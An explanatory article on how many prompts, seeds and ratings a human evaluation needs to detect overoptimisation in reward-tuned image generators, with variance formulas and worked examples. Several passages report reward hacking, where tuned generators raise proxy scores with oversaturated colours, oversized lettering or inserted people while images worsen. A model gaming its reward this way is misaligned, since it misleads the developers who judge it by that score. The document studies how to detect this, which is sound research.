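# How many prompts, images and ratings a human evaluation needs to detect overoptimisation in image generators

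## What a human evaluation of a reward-tuned image generator has to detect

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current models start from random noise and remove it in a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. The starting noise is called the seed, and the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. Developers first train the model on a large collection of captioned images. Many then tune it so that its pictures score well on an automatic measure of quality, because asking people to rate every picture during training would take far too long. This tuning often improves the pictures, but if it goes on too long, they get worse while the automatic score keeps rising. People have to look at the pictures to establish that this has happened. The number of people and pictures needed depends on the kind of damage the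 evaluation is meant to detect.

### Tuning against a proxy reward

The automatic measure is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want. Some proxy rewards are models fitted to many votes, in each of which a person sees two images made for the same prompt and picks the better one. The model takes a prompt and an image and returns a number r. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that people prefer image A to image B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of one half. The reward behind *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) is based on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators, but its developers still added a separate penalty for tricks they had seen generators use to raise the score. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image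 Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that attractive faces also raise preference models' scores.

Other proxy rewards are ordinary software. A text-reading program can compare the words in the picture with the words in the prompt. An object detector can check whether a picture contains the two trains described in the prompt. GenEval, a common benchmark that also serves as a reward, uses an object detector.

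Flow-GRPO, a widely used tuning method, runs in a loop. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the proxy reward scores each of them, and the training step makes the images above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Repeated over many prompts, this pushes the generator towards the maximum of

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(tuned model ‖ original model),

where x is an image, c is its prompt and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's output has moved from the original's. The constant β sets the price of moving. The penalty slows all movement, good and bad alike. Some other methods pass the gradient of the reward straight back into the generator, without comparing images in groups.

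Human opinion enters that formula only through r. Overoptimisation is tuning past the point where a higher proxy reward comes with images that people judge to be better. Most papers in this field call it reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also defines it as the reward going up while humans judge the images to be of lower quality.

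### What overoptimised images look like

The damage depends on the reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the open generator Janus-Pro separately against four rewards: a human-preference reward called HPS, an object detector, a model that checks the match between prompt and image, and a mix of HPS and the detector. Tuning against HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures. Tuning against the detector or the matching model produced simple scenes with the requested object in the middle and little else. Distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects melting into one another appeared with all four rewards.

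To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible artefacts, and checked whether each reward scored the clean image higher. HPS did so in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Tuning a generator on either reward therefore does little to discourage artefacts such as a bent racket. The colour problem also occurs when models fill in missing parts of images. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a model tuned on HPSv2 for this task produced excessively bright, overly intricate results.

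Reward tuning can change the content of images as well as their colour. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against their own reward. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none, because the reward tended to score pictures with people higher. It also drifted towards an anime or illustrated style when the prompt didn't specify one. They also tracked PickScore, a preference model they had not used in the tuning. It rose with the proxy reward at first, then stalled or fell. That is a useful warning sign, but PickScore is also automatic and could miss some of the same faults as the proxy.

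Oversized text is perhaps the easiest case to understand. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, studied generators tuned against a text-reading reward. In one example, the lettering was correct to a human eye but too slanted for the software, which scored it 0.50 out of 1. Tuning with Flow-GRPO made the letters large and upright, which raised the score to 1.0 but left little room for the rest of the picture. In another example, a giant banner replaced the map that was supposed to be shown.

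### The GDRO user study

Wang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation of four generators: the untuned FLUX.1, a model tuned with their own method, GDRO, and two checkpoints from a Flow-GRPO run, taken after 160 and 400 training steps. They randomly picked 20 sets of images from the text-rendering task, each with one image per generator. Twenty-one people looked at each set and chose a winner for text accuracy, for match with the prompt, and for general quality. They could also declare a tie among the three tuned models. That makes 420 votes per criterion, and the published percentages fit that total exactly.

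| Generator | Text-reading score | Wins, text accuracy | Wins, match with prompt | Wins, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, untuned | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among tuned models | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Tuning did improve the text, as the untuned model won only 8 of 420 votes on accuracy. Raters mostly did not notice the later rise in the text-reading score from 0.87 to 0.95, and called the tuned models a tie more than four times out of five. On quality, the untuned model won 139 votes and the checkpoint with the highest text-reading score won 34. GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint have the same text-reading score to two decimals, yet GDRO won almost twice as many quality votes, so the proxy reward alone is not enough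 to tell whether a generator has been overoptimised.

Raters chose among four images, but if the odds between two images stay the same when others are added, 139 votes against 34 imply that the heavily tuned checkpoint would win about 20% of head-to-head comparisons. Detecting an effect that large takes very little data. Wang and colleagues call the gap significant and report the percentages without intervals, and because 21 people judged the same 20 sets, the 420 votes carry less information than 420 independent comparisons would. These limitations hardly matter for a drop from 33% to 8%, but they matter a great deal when a generator is only slightly better or worse than the one it replaces, as is usual when a careful developer stops tuning early.

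### From prompts to a win rate

Most human evaluations of image generators use pairs, and they all follow roughly the same path.

A human evaluation begins with a prompt suite, a fixed list of prompts. Ba and colleagues drew 300 at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts. *HPSv3++* (2026) used 100, and *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used the first 30 prompts of a test set. The suite limits what the evaluation can detect. Wang and colleagues noticed that on GenEval, an automatic score for how well images match their prompts kept rising while the images turned into almost flat drawings. GenEval prompts specify only objects, colours, counts and positions, so an image can lose all other detail and still match. A suite without prompts for detailed scenes has the same weakness with human raters, at least if they are asked about the match.

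Next, both generators make images for every prompt. One seed per prompt is common, and Wang and colleagues kept the seed fixed for all prompts and methods. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used at least 32 seeds per prompt in its main comparison of tuned generators with their untuned originals, and up to 128 on prompts that either model mostly failed. With a single seed, an evaluator cannot tell whether the tuned model handles a prompt badly or had an unlucky draw of noise.

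Raters then see the two images and choose. They should not know which model made which image, the order should be shuffled, and they should work alone, as the labellers did for most of *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*. The question needs equally careful wording. In *HPSv3++*, twelve annotators picked the image that matched the prompt better and looked better overall, so each person had to decide how to weigh the two. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, the annotator gave separate answers for text accuracy and visual quality. Separate answers are useful because, in the GDRO votes, a single question about text would have missed the damage entirely. However, the *Manifold Drift* study had only one annotator, who was also an author of the paper, so it provides no evidence on whether other people would agree.

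Each answer is one judgment. The win rate is the share of judgments, excluding ties, that favour the tuned model over the comparison model. The margin δ is the win rate minus one half, so a win rate of 55% gives +0.05, 45% gives −0.05, and an even split gives zero. The annotators for *HPSv3++* preferred its generator 77.5% of the time, a margin of +0.275. Both generators had been tuned, each with a different reward, so the result ranks the two rewards but doesn't show whether either generator beats the untuned original.

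Ba and colleagues did compare with the original and reported a win rate of 76.34%, but it is unclear how many judgments that figure is based on. All seven win rates in their table match a whole number of wins out of 93 (76.34% is 71 out of 93), although the study had 300 prompts and ten annotators. Probably either each percentage is based on fewer votes than the description suggests, or the annotators' answers were pooled in some way first.

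Suppose an evaluator draws 400 prompts at random, makes one pair of images for each, and collects one judgment per pair, each from a different person. The tuned model wins 212 times, so its win rate is 53% and the estimated margin is +0.03.

Another 400 prompts and another 400 people would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, which here is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from −0.019 to +0.079. Intervals built this way contain the true margin in 95% of studies. Since this interval includes zero, the evaluator cannot rule out that people are indifferent or slightly prefer the old model.

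The significance level is the risk of a false alarm that the evaluator accepts, by convention 5%. At that level, if the true margin were zero, the evaluator would still report a difference in one study out of twenty. With 400 judgments, the evaluator reports a difference only when the estimated margin is more than 0.049 from zero.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the true margin is +0.03, the estimate exceeds 0.049 in only about 22% of studies, so an evaluator who sees "no significant difference" has learned almost nothing about whether there is a change of that size. The minimum detectable margin is the true margin that a study would detect 80% of the time. For 400 judgments of this simple kind, it is 0.07, a win rate of 57%. Real studies often show several seeds of one prompt or show one pair to several people, which adds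 terms to the formula for the standard error.

### Two patterns with the same average

A win rate is an average over prompts, so very different generators can have the same win rate. Tuning may make images slightly better on nearly every prompt, or better on most prompts and much worse on a few. The second outcome is a localised regression, in which quality falls on one or more slices while the overall average stays the same or rises. A slice is a group of prompts with a common feature, such as counting, hands or rendered text.

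The documented failures give good reason to expect that overoptimisation harms some prompts more than others. A generator that tends to insert people will spoil a picture of an empty beach but not one of a crowd. A drift towards anime affects prompts that leave the style open. According to *Position* (2025), reward models give lower scores to images that faithfully follow prompts for unconventional or unattractive pictures, and generators aligned to conventional taste produce something prettier instead, which users who want pretty pictures would never notice.

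Ba and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the damage falls on a subset of prompts. Each prompt has a ceiling, the highest reward that an acceptable picture of that subject can earn, and the ceilings differ between prompts. In their account, tuning drives all prompts towards one common target, and where the target is above a prompt's ceiling, pictures can only get closer to it by becoming unacceptable. They seem to overstate the role of the common target, which is a constant in the loss they analyse and so drops out of the gradient. The harm comes from the lack of anything in training that stops the reward rising past each prompt's own ceiling. Either explanation predicts damage on a subset of prompts. Ba and colleagues also warn that averages can stay "misleadingly positive" while this happens. They mean averages of automatic scores, but averages of human votes can hide the damage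 in the same way.

Take a tuned generator whose true margin is +0.04 on 95% of prompts and −0.25 on the remaining 5%. On the large group it wins 54% of comparisons, a modest improvement. On the small group it wins 25%, so people prefer the old model three times out of four. The average margin is

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × (−0.25) = 0.038 − 0.0125 = +0.0255,

a win rate of about 52.6%. Compare it with another generator whose margin is +0.0255 on every prompt. A developer would want to release the uniformly better one and to repair the other first, or at least to know which prompts it spoils. With one judgment on each of 300 randomly drawn prompts, both generators would on average win about 158 votes to 142. Around fifteen of those prompts would belong to the damaged slice, and the evaluator may not know in advance which fifteen.

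## How prompts, seeds and raters add to the error of a result

An evaluator with money for 2,400 votes could take 2,400 prompts, make one pair of images for each, and show each pair to one person, or take 200 prompts, make four pairs for each, and show each pair to three people. Both plans estimate the average margin without bias, but the standard error of the second can easily be twice as large. This is because votes on the same prompt partly repeat each other, and votes on the same image pair do so even more.

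### The variance formula

Score a vote 1 if the rater prefers the tuned model's image and 0 if not. The tuned model may be better or worse on this prompt than it usually is. It may have drawn a lucky or unlucky seed. The rater may also disagree with most other people about the pair. In symbols,

y = ½ + δ + a + b + e,

where δ is the overall margin, a is the difference between this prompt's margin and δ, b is the difference between this pair's margin and the prompt's margin, and e is the difference between this vote and the average vote on the pair. Each of a, b and e averages zero. Their variances are the prompt variance σ²_P, the seed variance σ²_S and the rater noise σ²_R.

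Now average the votes over P prompts, with S image pairs per prompt and R ratings per pair. All SR votes on a prompt share the same a, so each a has a weight of 1/P in the overall average. The P independent values of a therefore contribute P × σ²_P/P², or σ²_P/P, to the variance of the result. By the same argument, the PS values of b contribute σ²_S/(PS) and the PSR values of e contribute σ²_R/(PSR). Independent errors add, which gives

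variance of the estimated margin = σ²_P/P + σ²_S/(PS) + σ²_R/(PSR).

The standard error is the square root of this sum.

The variances due to prompts, seeds and raters must add up to the total variance of a single vote. For a vote of 0 or 1 with a win rate of w, that total is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.2475 for a win rate of 55%. With an even split, the whole 0.25 comes from differences between prompts and seeds if raters agree about every pair, and from rater noise if every pair divides them evenly.

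Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive standard errors of the same form for psychology experiments in which people respond to stimuli, such as words or faces, under two conditions. When every stimulus appears in both conditions, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The same happens in image evaluations, because both generators are given the same prompts. If a prompt is equally hard for both, that difficulty adds nothing to σ²_P, which measures only how much the margin between the generators varies from prompt to prompt.

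The formula assumes that the evaluator draws prompts at random from the population of interest, uses fresh seeds for every prompt, and collects the same number of votes on each pair, with every vote from a different person. Real studies often break one of these assumptions. The GDRO study, for example, used one seed for all its prompts. If the noise pattern from that seed suits one generator whatever the prompt, adding prompts will not average out the advantage. Training also involves random choices, so the formula covers only claims about the particular checkpoint tested. To claim that a tuning method tends to overoptimise, an evaluator needs several training runs and a further term in the formula for the differences between them.

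### 2,400 judgments, spent five ways

Suppose the prompt variance is 0.05, the seed variance 0.08 and the rater noise 0.12. These illustrative values add up to 0.25, the variance of a near-even vote. The true values depend on the generators and the prompts. A prompt variance of 0.05 means that the margins of individual prompts typically lie about 0.22 from the average. Rater noise of 0.12 means that two people shown the same pair agree 76% of the time.

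For 200 prompts, four pairs and three ratings, the variance is

0.05/200 + 0.08/800 + 0.12/2,400 = 0.00025 + 0.00010 + 0.00005 = 0.00040,

and the standard error is 0.020. The minimum detectable margin is 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance at the 5% level, plus 0.84 to do so in 80% of studies. Here it is 0.056, a win rate of 55.6%. With one vote on each of 2,400 prompts, the variance is 0.25/2,400, the standard error is 0.010 and the minimum detectable margin is 0.029. The table adds three plans in between.

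| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Ratings per pair | Standard error | Minimum detectable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 12 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| 800 | 1 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| 800 | 3 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

With the number of prompts fixed at 200 or 800, spreading the votes over new image pairs is better than collecting three on each pair. Votes on new pairs average out both the random variation between seeds and the disagreement between raters, while extra votes on the same pair average out only the disagreement.

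The average of the 2,400 votes in the 200-prompt study has a variance of 0.00040, the same as 625 independent votes would give. In a two-way comparison the size of the GDRO study, with 20 prompts, one pair per prompt and 21 raters, the same variance components would give a standard error of 0.082, so the 420 votes would be about as precise as 37 independent ones.

To estimate the error variance of a finished study's result, the evaluator can average the votes for each prompt, compute the variance of those P averages, and divide by P. This estimate includes all three components, because prompts, seeds and raters all make the prompt averages differ. The separate components matter for planning the next study.

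### Why more seeds and more ratings stop helping

The prompt term, σ²_P/P, does not depend on S or R, so adding seeds or ratings does not reduce it. Extra seeds give a better estimate of how the tuned model does on the prompts in the suite, and extra ratings give a better estimate of what people think of the resulting images. Neither provides information about how the model would do on other prompts.

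In the example, the prompt term alone is 0.00025. Collecting ten times as many ratings, 30 for each of the 800 pairs, would require 24,000 judgments and lower the minimum detectable margin only from 0.056 to 0.053. Even with unlimited seeds and raters, the minimum would be 0.044. If the true margin is +0.03, no study on 200 prompts can have power above about one half with these components, however many raters the evaluator hires. A study with one vote on each of 2,400 prompts would detect that margin 84% of the time.

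Psychologists have studied this problem in experiments where a sample of people judges a sample of stimuli. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants*, found that when everyone responds to the same stimuli, adding people usually raises power only towards a maximum below one, which depends on the stimulus sample and may be low. In their plotted examples, with 8 or 32 stimuli and up to 4,096 participants, power levelled off below one. They call this surprising because, in their experience, many researchers assume that enough participants will eventually give adequate power. They also cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli.

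*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) makes the same split for language models that answer test questions. Prediction noise is the variation between answers to one question, and data noise is the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging over many answers reduces only prediction noise. In the paper's simplest example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. There is no prediction noise, because each model would repeat its answers if asked again. The second model is still not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

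### A few raters who judge everything

So far every vote has come from a different person. Most studies instead use a small panel, whose members each apply their own tastes to every prompt. If tuning has made the colours stronger, a rater who likes strong colours may favour the tuned model whether the prompt asks for a beach, a portrait or a bowl of fruit.

Write σ²_J for the variance between people in this overall leaning, and suppose that J raters each give an equal share of the votes. Each rater's leaning has a weight of 1/J in the overall average. The leaning was previously part of rater noise, so it moves out of that term and into its own:

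variance = σ²_P/P + σ²_S/(PS) + (σ²_R − σ²_J)/(PSR) + σ²_J/J.

The last term shrinks only with more raters, not with more prompts or seeds. Suppose 0.01 of the 0.12 of rater noise comes from overall leanings, so that a typical rater's personal win rate is about ten points from the average person's. If three people judge all 800 pairs in the 200-prompt study, the standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.061 and the minimum detectable margin from 0.056 to 0.17. Even these figures are optimistic, because three people give a very poor estimate of how much people differ. With 60 raters giving 40 votes each, the standard error is 0.024, and with 240 raters it is 0.021. With a single annotator, as in the *Manifold Drift* study, the standard error would be at least 0.10 however many images that person looked at.

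Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring the fact that the same raters judge many items. They used datasets of text that many people had rated for safety or offensiveness, with records of who gave each rating. From these they simulated two models, one with some of its responses randomly altered, and tested whether the difference between them was significant. In one dataset, 123 people had all rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal) was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept each rater's answers together. In another dataset, each batch of 20 comments had been rated by the same group of people. Accounting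 for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These are text ratings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to images, but the formula implies an effect in the same direction.

A rater can also have tastes that apply only to some prompts, such as a dislike of anime, which matters only where the prompt leaves the style open. Judd and colleagues report a study by Hönekopp in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance, and individual raters' liking for particular faces accounted for 33%. These tastes add less error than an overall leaning, because they average out over combinations of raters and prompts. But if the same person judges all four pairs for a prompt, that taste affects all four votes, so it is better to give each rater at most one pair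 per prompt.

The choice of prompts for each rater also matters. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people give 15 responses each. The experiment has 15 stimuli if everyone sees the same set and 450 if each person sees a different set. The second design has more power for the same amount of work per person. Psychologists may struggle to find 450 suitable stimuli, but image evaluators can usually find 450 prompts.

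### These prompts, or the prompts users will write

The error includes the prompt term, σ²_P/P, if the claim is about the prompts that users will write, because the 200 prompts are then a sample. If the claim is only that people prefer the tuned model's images on these 200 prompts, the term drops out, because a repeat of the study would use the same prompts. In the example, this reduces the variance from 0.00040 to 0.00015, the standard error from 0.020 to 0.012 and the minimum detectable margin from 0.056 to 0.034.

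The second kind of claim is far more common, but researchers often calculate the error as though they were making the first. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in the title of a 1973 critique of his field's statistics. Suppose an experimenter times people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, finds that they read the nouns faster, and tests the difference only against the variation between people. A significant result shows that other people would also read those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs. But a few unusually easy nouns could have produced the difference, so the result doesn't show that people read nouns in general faster than verbs.

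Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) treat language materials as a sample because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. The same reason applies to prompts, most of which are phrases or sentences that nobody has written before.

The fallacy produces false alarms. An evaluator who treats the 2,400 votes on 200 prompts as independent calculates a standard error of 0.010, when the real one is 0.020. If the true average margin over all users' prompts is zero, the evaluator would report a difference in about 32% of studies instead of 5%. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that tests which allow for variation only between people, or only between words, can exceed the intended false-alarm rate at least tenfold in extreme cases.

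It is sometimes right to treat the prompts as fixed, which leaves the prompt term out of the error. Wang gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where the learner needs to know only those questions. Similarly, a developer may keep a list of prompts on which results must never get worse. Prompts can also be treated as fixed in a comparison of two checkpoints on a public benchmark, as long as the conclusion is about the benchmark score. If the developer concludes that users will prefer the new model, the error must include the prompt term, because users will write other prompts.

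Repeating a study on the same prompts can't reveal the error that comes from the choice of prompts, because both studies share any peculiarities of those prompts. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that a replication should use new but comparable stimuli for the same reason that it uses new people, and that it often needs more stimuli.

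The prompt term in the formula covers only the chance variation from drawing prompts at random, so keeping it doesn't correct for a badly chosen suite. If a team writes its own prompts, or takes the first 30 from a file, the suite may lean towards certain subjects, and no standard error calculated from the votes will include that bias. A random sample from a public collection of prompts supports a claim about that collection, but the collection may not resemble what users will ask for.

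### How costs decide the number of pairs and ratings

If judgments are the only expense, the best plan follows from the formula with little work. With the total N = PSR held constant, the variance is

(SR × σ²_P + R × σ²_S + σ²_R)/N.

Raising S or R can only increase the top line, so the best plan is one pair per prompt and one rating per pair, whatever the values of the components.

Prompts and images also cost something. Let c_P be the cost of obtaining a prompt, c_S the cost of making an image pair, and c_R the cost of a rating. The total cost is P(c_P + S × c_S + SR × c_R). Minimising the variance for a given total gives

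S = √[(c_P/c_S) × (σ²_S/σ²_P)] and R = √[(c_S/c_R) × (σ²_R/σ²_S)].

A step is worth repeating when it costs little compared with the step above it and adds a lot of variation. R depends on the cost of making an image pair relative to the cost of judging it, but not on the cost of a prompt.

Take illustrative prices of 1 cent for a prompt from an existing collection, 1 cent to generate a pair and 10 cents for a rating. With the components used above, the formula gives R = 0.39, and since a pair needs at least one rating, R is 1. Every new pair then brings a rating with it, so the rule for S has to use their combined cost of 11 cents and combined variance of 0.20:

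S = √[(1/11) × (0.20/0.05)] = 0.60,

which again means one. A second pair per prompt starts to pay when a prompt costs more than half as much as a rated pair, here 5.5 cents. Drawing prompts from a log is usually cheaper than that, but writing and checking them by hand may not be. At one dollar per prompt, the best plan is about six pairs for each prompt, still with one rating per pair. A second rating would pay only if making images were expensive relative to judging them, as it could be for long videos.

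Psychologists face a similar choice between testing more people and giving each person more trials, and *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that testing more people gives the greatest statistical power. But on language benchmarks, repeated answers can help a lot. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 164 questions, and software marks the answers. Wang estimates that comparing two models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces the smallest significant difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Adding questions to an established benchmark is difficult and getting another answer is easy, while the reverse is usually true of human judgments of images.

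Pandita and colleagues recommend more ratings per item, which seems to contradict the rule, but most of their measures first combine an item's ratings into a majority answer or a distribution of answers. A handful of ratings estimates either one poorly. A win rate doesn't need this step, because a single vote is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the margin on its pair, and the noise averages out over prompts. Repeat ratings can have other uses, such as catching careless raters.

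The rule also applies only to the average. With one vote per prompt, an evaluator cannot separate prompt variance from seed variance or rater noise, because each vote contains all three. The two generators described earlier have the same average margin, +0.0255, but one is slightly better on every prompt and the other is much worse on 5% of them. If the evaluator draws prompts at random and has not sorted them into slices, each vote favours the generator being tested with probability 52.55%, independently of the other votes, and this is true for both generators. Their votes therefore follow the same distribution, and no analysis can tell the generators apart, even with a million prompts. Two votes per prompt, on different image pairs and from different people, would make it possible to tell them apart, because the covariance between such votes equals the prompt variance. The second generator's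 margins on the two groups of prompts differ by 0.29, so its prompt variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.29², or about 0.004. Distinguishing that from zero would require a great many prompts.

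## How much of the variance comes from prompts and how much from seeds

The prompt variance of 0.05 and the seed variance of 0.08 in the worked examples were illustrative. Anyone who wants to reuse prompts needs the true values, because they determine whether a second image pair for an old prompt is nearly as informative as a new prompt or adds almost nothing. Two older studies with human raters show that prompts and seeds both affect results, but they don't separate the two effects. More precise measurements exist for automatic scores and for language models.

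### Evidence from human raters

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared LAFITE, GLIDE, CogView2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each of the four generators made one image for each of 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 for fidelity (how much it looked like a real photo) and alignment (how well it matched the caption).

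To see how the results depended on the number of prompts, they drew n of the 1,000 captions at random, recalculated the averages, and repeated this 500 times. When n was small, the ranges holding the middle 90% of each model's averages overlapped heavily, so a different draw of captions could easily have reversed the order of two models.

The paper gives the threshold for a reliable result as more than 100 prompts when describing the experiment, but as more than 500 samples when citing the same experiment in its literature survey. The gaps between the models' scores probably explain the difference. Neighbouring models were at least 0.37 points apart on fidelity, but on alignment LAFITE scored 3.73 and CogView2 3.55, a gap of only 0.18. The number of prompts needed to separate two models grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if the scores vary about equally on both questions, 100 prompts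 for the closest pair on fidelity correspond to about 420 for the closest pair on alignment. By the same rule, two models 0.05 points apart would need about 5,500 prompts, so neither threshold is safe for comparing a tuned generator with a slightly different predecessor.

This experiment varied the number of prompts, but it does not measure prompt variance on its own. Each caption had one image per model and its own ratings, so drawing another caption also meant drawing another image and other ratings. An unlucky image looks the same in the results as a caption that the model handles badly. The spread of the results combines prompt variance, seed variance and a third of the rater noise.

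The same paper has better evidence that prompts matter, because Otani and colleagues repeated the ratings on two other prompt collections. For alignment, GLIDE scored 0.77 points below LAFITE on the COCO captions, 0.10 below on 1,337 prompts from PartiPrompts, and 0.06 above on DrawBench, which has 200 deliberately difficult prompts. Lucky seeds are unlikely to have caused such large shifts in averages over hundreds of prompts. Raters agreed less on DrawBench, and careless ratings can shrink the gaps between models, but they would probably have shrunk Stable Diffusion's lead over the runner-up too, and that lead hardly changed (0.62, 0.58 and 0.58 points). The difference between GLIDE and LAFITE evidently depends on the kind of prompt.

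The human evidence on seeds is older. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Liu and Chilton, 2021) used VQGAN+CLIP, an early system that adjusts an image step by step until it closely matches the prompt, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Liu and Chilton combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and made nine images for each combination, changing only the seed. Two people with backgrounds in art and media looked at each set of nine in a grid and marked any images that were significantly better or worse than the rest. The number of marked images was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but it was not in a parallel experiment with nine rewordings of each prompt (p = 0.55). Liu and Chilton recommend trying several seeds before giving up on a prompt.

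However, the two annotators barely agreed on which images stood out. Their kappa was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so personal taste may account for much of the apparent seed effect. The study also looked at only one generator. If a seed helps two generators equally, the margin between them doesn't change.

### Why a stable average says little about prompts

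Software can easily score thousands of images, so studies with automatic scores often use several seeds. In *Images Talk Back*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ways of steering image generators on the 553 prompts of GenEval, with six seeds per prompt. They report a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.0033 for the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1. On individual prompts, though, whether the model succeeds can depend on the seed. For another experiment, they collected 400 pairs of images in which the same model, given the same prompt, had succeeded with one seed and failed with another.

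Lucky and unlucky seeds largely cancel out over 553 prompts. Differences between prompts don't affect this stability, because every seed uses the same prompts. Suppose a generator scores 0.69, about what Yang and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and gets the same 69% of prompts right with every seed. Its score would not vary across seeds. But if the evaluator drew another 553 prompts at random, the score would typically change by √(0.69 × 0.31/553), or about 0.020, six times the reported variation between seeds. A stable average therefore shows that the suite has enough prompts to average out the seed noise, but not how much the result would change on other prompts.

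Wang points out that a chart tracking a score during tuning likewise shows only the noise from repeated answers, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. The curve can therefore be smooth and still misestimate the score on users' prompts.

A handful of suite averages gives a poor estimate even of the seed noise. Wang gives an example with 100 questions, each answered five times at random. An evaluator could compute five overall scores and take their variance, or measure the variation within each question and combine the results. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but the first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second. An evaluator who runs a suite with five seeds should therefore keep the score for every image.

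Some benchmarks fix the seed. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) did so to make its results reproducible when it tested 20 models on 1,000 prompts. Repeating such a run should give the same images, including any that benefited from lucky noise, so it can't show how much results vary between seeds.

### Seed noise in a tuned generator

A fixed seed does not always reproduce an image exactly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, tuned open image generators on corrections from a critic model and scored many checkpoints twice with the same seed, using one image per prompt. The second run used different batch sizes and lower-precision arithmetic, which slightly altered the images. The score, from 0 to 100, came from a model that answers questions about whether each image matches its prompt. The two scores differed with a standard deviation of 1.81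 points across 82 runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 3.35 points across 40 runs on FLUX.2-klein.

Li and colleagues treat the two scores as independent draws and divide by √2, which gives noise of about 1.3 and 2.4 points for a score based on one image per prompt. Using four seeds per prompt halves the noise, to 0.6 and 1.2 points. That is still large compared with their method's 1.9-point gain on FLUX.2-klein, although they also averaged over several training runs.

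These figures allow a rough comparison with the variation between prompts. The averages cover 400 prompts, so noise of 1.3 points means that images for a single prompt vary by about 1.3 × √400 = 26 points. Li and colleagues also report the gain over the untuned model for three groups of about 120 prompts, with standard errors. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the standard errors imply that the measured gain varied by 16 to 21 points from prompt to prompt. Seed noise of 26 points per image would alone make the gain vary by 13 to 18 points, depending on how many images went into the tuned model's averages. Seeds could therefore account for half or more of the variance in the measured gains on this automatic score.

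The same calculation fails for FLUX.2-klein, which casts doubt on the first result too. Noise of 2.4 points would mean 48 points per image, or 24 for an average of four images, but the measured gains varied by only 12 to 15 points between prompts. Something other than seed noise must therefore have moved many prompts in the same direction between the two evaluation runs, perhaps the rounding of the model's weights. If this also happened with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its seed noise is smaller than 26 points per image and the prompts account for more of the variation.

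The evidence is clearer that tuning helped some kinds of prompt more than others. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gain was 8.2 points for the third of prompts where the critic's revisions added the smallest share of new words, and 17.7 points for the third where they added the largest. The difference is about four standard errors.

### Do the results for language models carry over?

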